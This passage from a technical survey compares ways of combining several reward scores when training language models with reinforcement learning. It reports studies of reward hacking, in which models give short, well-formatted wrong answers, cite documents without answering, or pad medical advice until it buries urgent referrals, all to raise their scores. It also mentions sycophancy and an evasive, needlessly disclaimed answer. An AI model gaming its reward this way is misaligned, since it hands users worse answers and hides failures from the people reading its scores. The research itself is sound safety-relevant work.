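If the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes. The argument also holds for rewards that aren't sums, such as a weighted product of the measured attributes, so changing the functional form can't make up for omitting an attribute.

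In one example, the owner of a website that recommends content values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. No amount can go below zero, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The site starts with amounts of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. The reward covers only revenue and engagement quality, so the system moves resources towards them. The total can first rise to 20, when each amount is 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are 7.07 each and the other two are zero.

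The size of the loss depends on the form of the person's utility and of the resource constraint. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, utility eventually falls below any chosen level if and only if the feasible states above each utility level form a closed and bounded set. It is enough that utility and resource use are both additive, the resources needed for each additional unit of an attribute stay above some positive amount, and the utility gained per unit of resource keeps shrinking towards zero as an attribute grows.

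Suppose two attributes, $s_1$ and $s_2$, share 10 units of a resource that can be moved between them one for one. If utility is $s_1 + s_2$, every division is worth 10, even 15 and −5, so neglecting the second attribute doesn't lower utility. If utility is $-e^{-s_1} - e^{-s_2}$, an even split is worth about −0.01, but 15 and −5 is worth about −148.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either preventing the agent from changing the omitted attributes or having a person revise the reward at regular intervals. Language-model training usually stops long before the reward reaches its maximum, and many developers penalise drift from the starting model, so a single run may do much less damage than the theorem allows.

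### When reward rises and accuracy falls

A reward can fail even when it measures everything the designer cares about. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models on maths problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. In one run, the model learned to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers. Between steps 35 and 40, accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 because format and length together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2.

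The scoring rules explain why this raised the reward. An answer earned the full length score up to 2,800 tokens (words or parts of words) and none at 3,000, where the software cut it off. An answer cut off while still reasoning usually failed the format check too, because it lacked the closing tags. Suppose a long attempt finishes 70% of the time and is correct in 60% of those cases. If unfinished answers earn nothing, its expected reward is $0.7 \times 2.6 = 1.82$. A quick guess has a higher expected reward, 2.09, although it is right only 9% of the time, compared with 42% for the long attempt.

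Once most answers are quick guesses, the model also has less chance to learn from correct ones. GRPO compares answers within a group, so a group with no correct answers gives no signal about accuracy. If all problems were equally hard, about 9% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, compared with 47% at 0.090. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in. An answer that is correct and passes both other checks still earns the most, but the model rarely produces one.

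Easy scores often rise early. In *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer reviews of scientific papers, the scores for format and tool use reached their maximum within 100 steps and accounted for much of the early rise in total reward. The researchers kept these scores in the reward because without them a model could lose the ability to format its answers or call its tools.

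Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to change the weights during training. Let $\mu_i$ be the recent average of score $i$ and $\bar\mu$ the average over all $K$ scores. The new weight is

$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}, \qquad S_i = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{k(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\right).$$

$S_i$ is large when a score lags behind the others, $V_i$ when a score varies a lot relative to its average, and $P_i$ when a score has stopped improving or is getting worse. At step 40, with $k = 5$ and the format and length scores treated as equal, $S_i$ alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.61 and the other two 0.20 each. A wrong answer that passed the format and length checks would then earn 0.4 points, and a correct answer that failed both would earn 2.6.

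The table shows average scores on three sets of maths problems, out of 100.

| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| | equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| | adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | before training | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| | equal | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| | adaptive | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

Training with equal weights made Qwen3-4B much less accurate than before. Adaptive weights raised its accuracy by 23 points compared with equal weights, but lowered its format and length scores by about 24 and 25 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute these lower scores to hard problems, on which the model reasoned at length and reached the limit. If the designer valued the three scores equally, equal weights would have been better for this model. Adaptive weights are better only if a point of accuracy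 is worth more than about 2.1 points of format or length.

These experiments don't separate the benefit of adapting the weights from the benefit of favouring accuracy. Fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 raised accuracy to 45.9, but Yuan and colleagues didn't report a fixed weighting that favoured accuracy more strongly. The algorithm also mattered. With PPO, an older method that doesn't compare answers within a group, equal weights already gave an accuracy of 54.3, and adaptive weights raised it to 57.8. Most of the results come from single training runs.

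In a second task, models answered questions using retrieved documents and cited them. The easy way to earn reward was to cite the right document without answering the question. Adaptive weights raised both correctness and citation scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose from 37 to 66 and citation quality from 81 to 85.

Adaptive weights also change the goal of training. They push up whichever average is lowest, which is closer to maximising the smallest average than to maximising a sum with fixed weights. A designer who doesn't want equal averages has to build in a preference, as Yuan and colleagues did in one test. *Auto-Weighted Group Relative Preference Optimization for Multi-Objective Text Generation Tasks* (Ichihara and Jinnai, 2025) had earlier proposed adjusting weights according to how well the model had learned each objective so far.

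### Equal weights with unequal influence

Many developers score open-ended answers with a rubric, a checklist of criteria that a judge model applies to each answer. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards that average the judge's scores with equal weights. The score for each criterion was the log of the judge's probability of answering "yes" minus the log of its probability of answering "no".

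A judge's scores may separate answers that meet a criterion from those that don't much more widely for one criterion than for another. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$, as its average score on answers that meet it minus its average score on answers that don't. With $K$ criteria, meeting criterion $k$ adds $\Delta_k/K$ to the reward on average. For the judge Mistral-7B on one dataset, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion with a gain one standard deviation above the mean therefore had about two and a half times the influence of one with a gain one standard deviation below.

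Rescaling each criterion so that all the gains are equal, the obvious correction, made ranking worse when Fan and colleagues tested it. They rescaled using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The share of groups in which the reward ranked every answer correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26%.

To explain this, they split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

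$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk}).$$

Here, $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if answer $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not, $S_i$ is the number of criteria it meets, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain. The first part favours the answer that meets more criteria. The second comes from unequal gains and can favour either answer. The third is noise in the judge's scores. Equalising the gains removes the second part, but it divides each criterion's noise by its gain, so low-gain criteria become noisier relative to the rest.

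Suppose one criterion has a gain of 20 and another a gain of 2. The first answer meets both criteria. The second meets only the low-gain one, but the judge happens to score it 3 points higher there. The first answer leads by $20 - 3 = 17$ in the raw total, but trails by $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ after each difference is divided by its criterion's gain. A small gain often means that the judge can't assess the criterion well, so giving that criterion less weight can be sensible.

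Unequal gains still cause ranking mistakes. The raw scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the second part favoured the better answer, but only 86% when it favoured the worse one. To reduce these mistakes, Fan and colleagues clip extreme scores. For each prompt, their method divides the judge's scores into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and replaces any score outside the two medians with the nearer one. This raised the share of correctly ranked groups from 75.3% to 77.2%. With a larger judge, it raised the share from 37.0% to 42.1% on a harder dataset but lowered it from 81.6% to 81.0% on another test. Over three runs each, models trained on clipped scores averaged 52.2 on a writing benchmark and models trained on raw scores averaged 45.8, compared with 43.3 before training.

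These tests define the correct ranking by how many criteria each answer meets, which limits what they can show about weights. Fan and colleagues found that using the dataset's official importance weights lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two. But unequal weights would tend to disagree with a plain count even if they described people's priorities perfectly.

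### Normalising each reward separately

Differences in scale also affect rewards that don't come from a judge. In one task in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), models learned to call software tools. The correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and the format score from 0 to 1, so a perfect call was worth 6 points more than a completely wrong one, while correct formatting was worth 1. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that when GRPO divides the total reward by its standard deviation, the reward with the largest scale can dominate.

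GRPO also loses information. Suppose a group has two answers, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one answer fails both checks, the other gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it passes one check or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each score within the group before adding them, so the better answer gets 0.71 for passing one check and 1.41 for passing both. It then rescales the advantages across all prompts in the batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

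On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%, and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When training instead subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. On maths problems with a length limit, models trained with GDPO usually gave shorter answers than those trained with GRPO, and often more accurate ones. But on AIME, a difficult school competition, the length limit left all three models less accurate after training with either method than before it, though GDPO's normalisation made the drop smaller.

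Normalising each reward separately changes how the rewards trade off against each other, and the new trade-off depends on the group of answers. Suppose four of eight answers are correct and seven have the right format. After normalisation, a correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one, while a well-formatted answer scores about 3 points more than the badly formatted one. The rarer a failure is, the larger its penalty, even if the designer gave both scores the same weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a record of training experiments, similarly warns that normalising every reward dilutes the signal from correctness. Four runs with variants of GDPO failed to beat a baseline in which other rewards counted only after correctness, but at least one of them ran out of memory, so they are weak evidence against the method.

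Ordinary GRPO can also cancel a designer's weights. If every answer in a group is wrong, the accuracy term adds nothing to the differences between them. If the answers then differ only in format, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives the same advantages whether format has a weight of 0.1 or 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents trained with a small extra reward at each step. Changing that reward's weight over a tenfold range made no difference, and training collapsed every time. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), dividing by a small standard deviation also amplifies noise in the updates.

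Normalisation also does not make the weights easy to adjust. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, with little effect on how often answers exceeded the limit on AIME. Overlong answers became clearly more common only at 0.25. Similarly, the linear agent does not switch tasks until a change in cost is large enough to give another task higher utility. Changing the weights had a more predictable effect when only correct answers could earn the length reward.

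### When a weighted sum is adequate

A weighted sum is a reasonable choice if the designer would trade one score for another at the same rate at every combination of scores that training is likely to produce. This can be true even if her utility is curved, because any smooth function is nearly linear over small changes. A run that moves accuracy from 80% to 83% needs a much less precise formula than one that starts at 10%.

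The form also matters less when the scores tend to rise together. In a third experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models on ArmoRM's scores for the helpfulness, correctness and coherence of open-ended answers. These scores were highly correlated, and adaptive weights raised the average only from 78.9 to 79.5 on one model and from 81.0 to 81.6 on the other. ArmoRM also supplied the test scores, so even these small gains might not reflect better answers.

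A weighted sum can also give one pass-or-fail score priority over the others, as weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.1 do for accuracy. In the earlier comparison, equal weights gave the quick guess 2.09 and the long attempt 1.82. Weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 make them almost equal, at 1.64 for the guess and 1.68 for the long attempt. With weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.1, the guess scores 0.39 and the long attempt scores higher, at 0.63. Normalisation can still undo this priority in groups where every answer is wrong.

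Designers can catch many of these problems with little effort. Three pass-or-fail scores have only eight possible combinations, so a designer can calculate the total for each and check that the totals rank the combinations as she intends. She can also track each score separately during training, since Hugging Face's software records them by default. In Yuan and colleagues' run, the total reward showed no sign of a problem between steps 35 and 40, but the accuracy curve had fallen by almost two-thirds.

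## Curved, gated and all-or-nothing rewards

Under a weighted sum, a wrong answer that is short and tidy can gain enough on length and format to make up for what it loses on accuracy. Designers can limit this in two main ways. They can use a curved formula, in which a drop in a score lowers the reward more than an equal rise increases it, or they can withhold credit until an answer meets certain criteria.

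### Curves applied before summing

The minimum of the scores allows no compensation at all, but it gives a model no credit for improving anything except its weakest quality. A soft minimum, also called soft maximin because training maximises it, is less strict:

$$R = -T\ln\sum_i e^{-r_i/T}.$$

If $T$ is close to zero, $R$ is close to the lowest score, and if $T$ is very large, $R$ ranks answers by their average score. Suppose $T = 1$. If an answer scores 0 on one quality and 3 on another, a small gain on the first is worth about 20 times as much as an equal gain on the second. If both scores start at 0 and one falls by more than 0.69, no rise in the other can make up for it. The formula is separable because it is an increasing transformation of a sum of terms $-e^{-r_i/T}$, and each score gets the same kind of curve that Forethought proposed for an AI's resources.

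*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) uses a different version, a weighted average in which each score's weight is proportional to $e^{-r_i/T}$. This average can fall when a score improves, whereas the logarithmic version always rises. At $T = 1$, scores of 0 and 1 give a reward of 0.27, but scores of 0 and 3 give 0.14, because the higher score's weight shrinks faster than the score grows.

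Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a curve from a definition of success. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. They want the trained model to give the answers that the starting model would give if we kept only the good ones, which means multiplying each answer's probability by its chance of being good. Training with the usual penalty for drift multiplies it by $e^{u}$ instead, where $u$ is the reward and the penalty has a weight of 1. The two match if

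$$u = \ln\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

To combine several qualities, the designer adds their log-sigmoid terms. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the judgments of the different qualities are independent, the total is the log of the probability that the answer is good on every quality.

Suppose people would prefer answer A to the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness. For answer B, the figures are 99% on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness. Measured from the reference, the raw scores add up to 4.4 for both answers, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The transformed reward favours A, which has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities, compared with 45% for B. An answer that only matches the reference on both qualities has a 25% chance of being good on both. If an answer's chance of being good on one quality is below 25%, its chance of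 being good on both is also below 25%, however high it scores on the other.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and counted how often its answers beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums at every level of drift. It also did better when they picked the best of up to 191 answers from the starting model, so the benefit doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

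The curve works only when a suitable reference score is subtracted first. Subtracting the reference without the curve changed nothing, since it shifts every answer to a prompt by the same amount and doesn't affect which are best. Using the curve without the reference gave worse results than the raw reward, because the zero of a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary. The reference also acts as a weight. If the harmlessness reference is easy to beat, that term soon levels off and training concentrates on helpfulness.

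### The Inada transformation

Economists often assume that the marginal utility of a good is unlimited when someone has none of it and falls towards zero as the amount grows. These are two of the Inada conditions. They inspired the curve that Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply to each reward before summing:

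$$f(r) = \begin{cases}\beta(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau\\ U(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r > \tau.\end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the score that counts as satisfactory, and $\beta$ sets the penalty below it. $U$ is a constant-relative-risk-aversion curve whose parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly further gains lose value. It is the natural logarithm at $\gamma = 1$ and linear at $\gamma = 0$.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in a later version of the paper, illustrate the problem with an example in which a user in a county jail asks about common ways to escape. One answer recommends destroying the building. Another mentions broken windows and warns of the harm this could cause. The first answer is far more harmful, but both answers have the same total score for helpfulness and harmlessness.

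In the experiment, the researchers transformed only the harmlessness score, with $\tau = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. Before the transformation, an answer with 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness has the same total, 2, as an answer with 1 for each. After it, the first gets $4 - 4 = 0$ and the second $1 + \ln 2 = 1.69$. But if the first answer's helpfulness rose to 6, it would score higher than the second. Below the threshold, a point of harmlessness is always worth two points of helpfulness, so enough helpfulness can still make up for any harmlessness score, however low. Because this rate is constant, the curve also doesn't meet the Inada condition at low scores.

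Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on the transformed reward. A 27-billion-parameter model then judged its answers against those of a model trained on the plain sum. The table shows how often the judge chose the transformed-reward model, excluding ties, with the share of ties in brackets.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 75% (55% ties) | 52% (19% ties) |
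| No extra penalty: $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ | 88% (82% ties) | 7% (45% ties) |
| No levelling off: $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0$ | 65% (52% ties) | 60% (16% ties) |

Counting ties, the main version won 34% of the harmlessness comparisons and lost 11%. It also avoided some strange behavior seen in the model trained on the plain sum. When a user asked for hot dog toppings, that model listed none and added a disclaimer that it was not a doctor.

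The last row of the table suggests that the extra penalty matters more than the logarithm. The model did almost as well on average with two straight lines and a kink at zero as with the full curve. The middle row is harder to explain, because weakening the penalty for harmful answers should leave more room for helpfulness, but the model became evasive and lost nearly every decided comparison on helpfulness. The researchers report that results are sensitive to the parameters. They also compared the curve only with an equally weighted sum, so a plain sum with more weight on harmlessness might have produced some of the same gain.

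### Power means and geometric means

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine rewards using a power mean with $p \le 1$. Power means need rewards with a meaningful zero, which comparisons don't provide, so Xiong and Singh assume that a known baseline model earns the same known average reward on every objective.

A curved rule also makes training more expensive. With a weighted sum, a developer can train one model $\pi_i$ for each objective and combine them afterwards. If the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to 1, the best model for the combined reward is

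$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{\alpha_i}.$$

This works because each $\pi_i$ is the starting model multiplied by an exponential of its own reward, and multiplying exponentials adds the rewards. The developer can change the weights without retraining. The shortcut fails for other values of $p$, and a developer who trains directly on the power mean has to retrain after every change to $p$ or the weights.

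Xiong and Singh replace the curved problem with a series of linear ones. Suppose the designer wants an average of at least 3 on each of two objectives, and the current model averages 5 on the first and 1 on the second. The nearest acceptable point is 5 and 3, so the next linear problem puts all the weight on the second objective. They prove that this procedure approaches the best policy, and their practical version needs almost no further training once each objective has its own model.

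Their method applies the power mean to a model's average reward on each objective. Even when the power mean is set to the minimum, the method can accept a model whose answers each fail on one objective or another. A designer who cares about each answer has to apply the power mean to that answer's rewards before averaging across answers.

*C-MORAL*, a study of drug design, does this. Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *C-MORAL*, trained language models to modify a molecule so that some properties improve and others stay within a narrow range. They give each property a score between 0 and 1. For a property that should improve, the score is

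$$s = \sigma\big(\alpha(v - v^*)\big),$$

where $v$ is the property's value, $v^*$ is the target and $\alpha$ is larger for properties with a smaller required improvement. A molecule that just reaches the target scores 0.5. For a property that should stay the same, the score is the product of two such curves, one for each end of the range. The reward is the geometric mean of all the scores.

Suppose four properties should improve, and $\alpha$ is 5 divided by the required improvement. One molecule just reaches all four targets and scores 0.5 on each. Another beats three targets by a wide margin, scoring 0.99 on each, but leaves the fourth property unchanged and scores 0.007 on it. The second molecule has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.75 against 0.5, but the lower geometric mean, 0.28 against 0.5.

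Gao and colleagues also tried a version based on GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within a group of answers. They combined the normalised scores using a soft minimum. The table shows the share of molecules that a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model improved as instructed without harming the other properties.

| Reward | Trained with GRPO | Trained with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before this training | 33.7% | 33.7% |
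| Arithmetic mean | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Geometric mean (GRPO) or soft minimum (GDPO) | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same, with sigmoid scores | 48.9% | 47.0% |

Training on the arithmetic mean left the model worse than before. The average similarity between the new molecules and the originals also fell, from 0.58 to 0.35 or 0.28. The curved rules restored the similarity and raised the success rate. The full GRPO version raised success from 24.4% to 39.5% on combinations of properties that the starting model hadn't seen.

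The comparison probably overstates the harm done by averaging. The arithmetic mean did not use the sigmoid scores, so properties measured on larger scales could dominate it, whereas a geometric mean ranks molecules the same way whatever the units. Scale can't be the whole explanation, though, because GDPO's normalisation also removes differences of scale, and averaging did worst of all with GDPO. The same software estimated the properties in training and testing, so the models may also have learned to exploit its errors.

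### When the rule made no difference

Williams found that the rule used to combine preference scores hardly mattered. He trained a separate preference model for each of twelve principles, such as factuality, empathy and conciseness, using judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo. He combined the models' scores in seven ways: a weighted sum, the minimum, the weighted-average soft minimum, the median, a lower quantile, the geometric mean, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement between the scores.

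Language models trained on any of these rewards beat a model trained with a single preference model. But when GPT-4-Turbo compared the rules, the differences were "indistinguishable from noise", and the rules predicted human preferences about equally well.

These rules rest on very different assumptions. For example, the median doesn't depend on how far the lowest scores fall, while the minimum depends only on the lowest score. The rules can still give similar results for most answers if the scores rise and fall together, and Williams found fairly strong correlations between some of the principles. He also compared the trained models only for GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019 that may not have been able to exploit the differences between the rules. In *C-MORAL*, the goals conflicted and training optimized them much harder. The functional form therefore seems to matter most when a model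 can raise one score by lowering another and is trained long enough to learn how.

Separate scores also let a designer correct a weight without collecting new judgments. When Williams fitted weights to human preferences, the score for avoiding sycophancy got a negative weight, because people had tended to choose the more flattering answer. A designer who sees this can set the weight to zero.

### Rubrics whose criteria must hold together

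*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how a summed reward affects medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, with rubrics that typically had 20 to 30 criteria for each question. A judge model marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

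Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote answers four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Two other judge models, working without a rubric, also preferred the untrained model's answers, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they could decide.

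The cause was visible before training. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary, risky test did not lower the reward at all. A correct decision about urgency may add no more to the reward than a reminder to drink fluids, which is much easier to produce.

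Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its weight only if all its criteria hold:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i\in G_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k},$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, $G_k$ is a group and $W_k$ is the total weight of its criteria. If the criteria hold independently with probabilities $p_i$, the value of making criterion $i$ more likely is proportional to the product of the other probabilities in its group. In a group of four where each of the other criteria holds half the time, that is an eighth of the group's weight. If each holds 90% of the time, it is 73%. So the reward pays for finishing a stage and pays little for isolated fragments.

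ProRubric also uses a language model to rewrite each group as a short description. Each description ends with a clause that cancels the credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. The researchers trained several variants, with three runs of each, to find out which change mattered.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
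| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shorter answers and different weights recovered almost none. A penalty for drifting from the starting model helped only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

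Partial credit for each group did as well as ProRubric, and so did asking the judge to read the whole list and give one score from 1 to 10. The results therefore don't show that criteria have to be all-or-nothing. Neither variant gives credit for a criterion on its own. In the overall-score variant, however, the judge sets the trade-offs, so the designer can no longer see them in a formula.

ProRubric also stayed well below the untrained model on appropriateness. It still adds its groups' scores together, so a model can gain by writing more, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. Two judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether it was an improvement. One preferred the untrained model in 33% of decided pairs and the other in 80%. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's own example answers, with no reward, scored higher on appropriateness, at 66.3,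 with about the same coverage as ProRubric. But it lowered the model's score on a medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5, while ProRubric left that score unchanged.

On a smaller set of prompts, training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, where the criteria require real derivations, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The weighted sum did slightly better than ProRubric on a test of research questions that rewards breadth. Adding up points is the right rule if users want an answer to cover as many separate points as possible.

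### Gates and dependency graphs

A gate gives some criteria priority without requiring everything to hold. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models that answer questions about images, and label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is

$$R = m\sum_k w_k s_k,$$

where each score $s_k$ is between 0 and 1. The gate $m$ is 0 if any essential score is below 0.5, or if two or more are between 0.5 and 1, and it is 1 otherwise. (A second gate sets the reward to zero for faults such as endless repetition.)

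Suppose the final answer is essential and has a weight of 0.6, and two additional criteria have weights of 0.2 each. A response with a wrong final answer gets no reward, although a weighted sum would give it up to 0.4. The gate also makes the reward jump from 0 to 0.7 when the essential score rises from 0.49 to 0.5, if both additional criteria are met.

Yu and colleagues rescale the scores within each group of responses before they apply the gate, to make small differences visible. As a result, the gate can give zero to a response that comfortably passed every essential criterion. Suppose a question has two essential criteria, every response scores between 0.95 and 1 on both, and the pass mark used in rescaling is below 0.95. A response with the lowest score on both criteria is rescaled to 0.5 on each, and the gate then gives it zero.

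Models trained this way averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models rewarded only for the final answer and 73.5 before training. The method also changes how the system checks each criterion, and the main experiments don't test the gate separately. The gate's contribution is therefore unclear.

Sometimes one criterion makes sense only if another holds. An answer shouldn't get credit for using evidence well if its facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent such dependencies as a graph, which a language model draws up once for each rubric. Their method, GEAR, starts from the judge's estimate $p_i$ that criterion $i$ holds and reduces it if the criteria it depends on are doubtful:

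$$q_i = p_i\prod_{j}\big(q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big).$$

The product runs over the criteria that $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that criterion $i$ keeps if criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if criterion $i$ applies only when $j$ holds. The reward is then a weighted sum of the $q_i$. Suppose the judge gives 0.3 for correct facts and 0.9 for use of evidence, and the facts are a strong prerequisite. The evidence score falls to $0.9 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) = 0.40$. A plain sum would leave it at 0.9, and a hard gate at 0.5 would reduce it to zero.

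Lv and colleagues trained two models on medical, writing and legal tasks.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the plain sum, which the researchers attribute to errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly marks a prerequisite as failed, the model also loses credit for every criterion that depends on it. In human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the credit that answers deserved for dependent criteria, while the hard gate kept 23%.

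The choice of links also matters. On the medical benchmark, a graph with randomly rearranged links scored 55.8, slightly below the plain sum's 56.7, while GEAR scored 62.9. But a designer can get part of the benefit without a graph. When Lv and colleagues wrote each prerequisite into the text of the dependent criterion and used a plain sum, the average over both models and all tasks rose from 66.5 to 70.2, a little over half of GEAR's gain.

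Most of these tests use the same kind of rubric in training and evaluation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores from this kind of rubric rose while the advice got worse. Lv and colleagues have some evidence that avoids this problem. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's to the plain sum's in 73% of the cases they could decide. But they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether experts would consider them correct.

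### Costs and comparison

Strict rules can leave a model with little to learn from. Suppose a model meets each of ten criteria 70% of the time, independently. If all ten must hold, only 2.8% of its answers earn anything, and about 80% of sets of eight answers contain no success. GRPO learns only from reward differences within a set, so it learns nothing from those sets. If only three criteria must hold together, fewer than 4% of sets contain no success. With ProRubric's single group, about two thirds of the sets had identical rewards, which may explain its lower coverage.

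Strict rules also magnify the judge's mistakes. Yu and colleagues trained a judge that scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but with about three criteria per response, it scored only 87.3% of responses entirely correctly. If its errors were independent, it would score a full list of ten criteria correctly only 60% of the time. Some of its errors are also easy to exploit. On responses written to fool it, the judge gave undeserved credit 18% of the time, or 21% when no program checked the values it had extracted. Curved rules also magnify mistakes, but less severely. If the judge mistakenly raises one of two scores from 0.01 to 0.04, their geometric mean doubles, but their average rises by only 0.015.

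Most alternatives also have more settings to choose. A power mean adds one exponent to the weights, and the Inada transformation adds up to three parameters for each reward. The log-sigmoid transformation needs a reference score for every prompt. GEAR needs a graph with about 11 links for an average medical rubric. People checked 180 links across the three benchmarks and accepted 92%, but this check couldn't reveal missing links.

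The table compares the rules. A rule counts as separable if some increasing transformation makes it additive. The homotheticity entries assume that scores have a meaningful zero. Power means also require positive scores.

| Rule | Separable? | Homothetic? | How far can one score make up for another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | yes | yes | without limit, at a fixed rate |
| Soft minimum (logarithmic) | yes | no | up to a limit |
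| Sum of log-sigmoids | yes | no for scores, yes for the probabilities of beating the reference | up to a limit |
| Inada transformation, as tested | yes | no | without limit, but harmlessness below the threshold counts double |
| Power mean, $p$ between 0 and 1 | yes | yes | without limit, unless scores have a maximum |
| Geometric mean | yes | yes | for any loss that stops short of zero, unless scores have a maximum |
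| Power mean, $p$ below 0 | yes | yes | up to a limit |
| Minimum | no | yes | not at all |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | between groups only | scaling has no meaning for pass-or-fail scores | between groups only |
| Gate on essential criteria | only among answers that pass | no | only among answers that pass |
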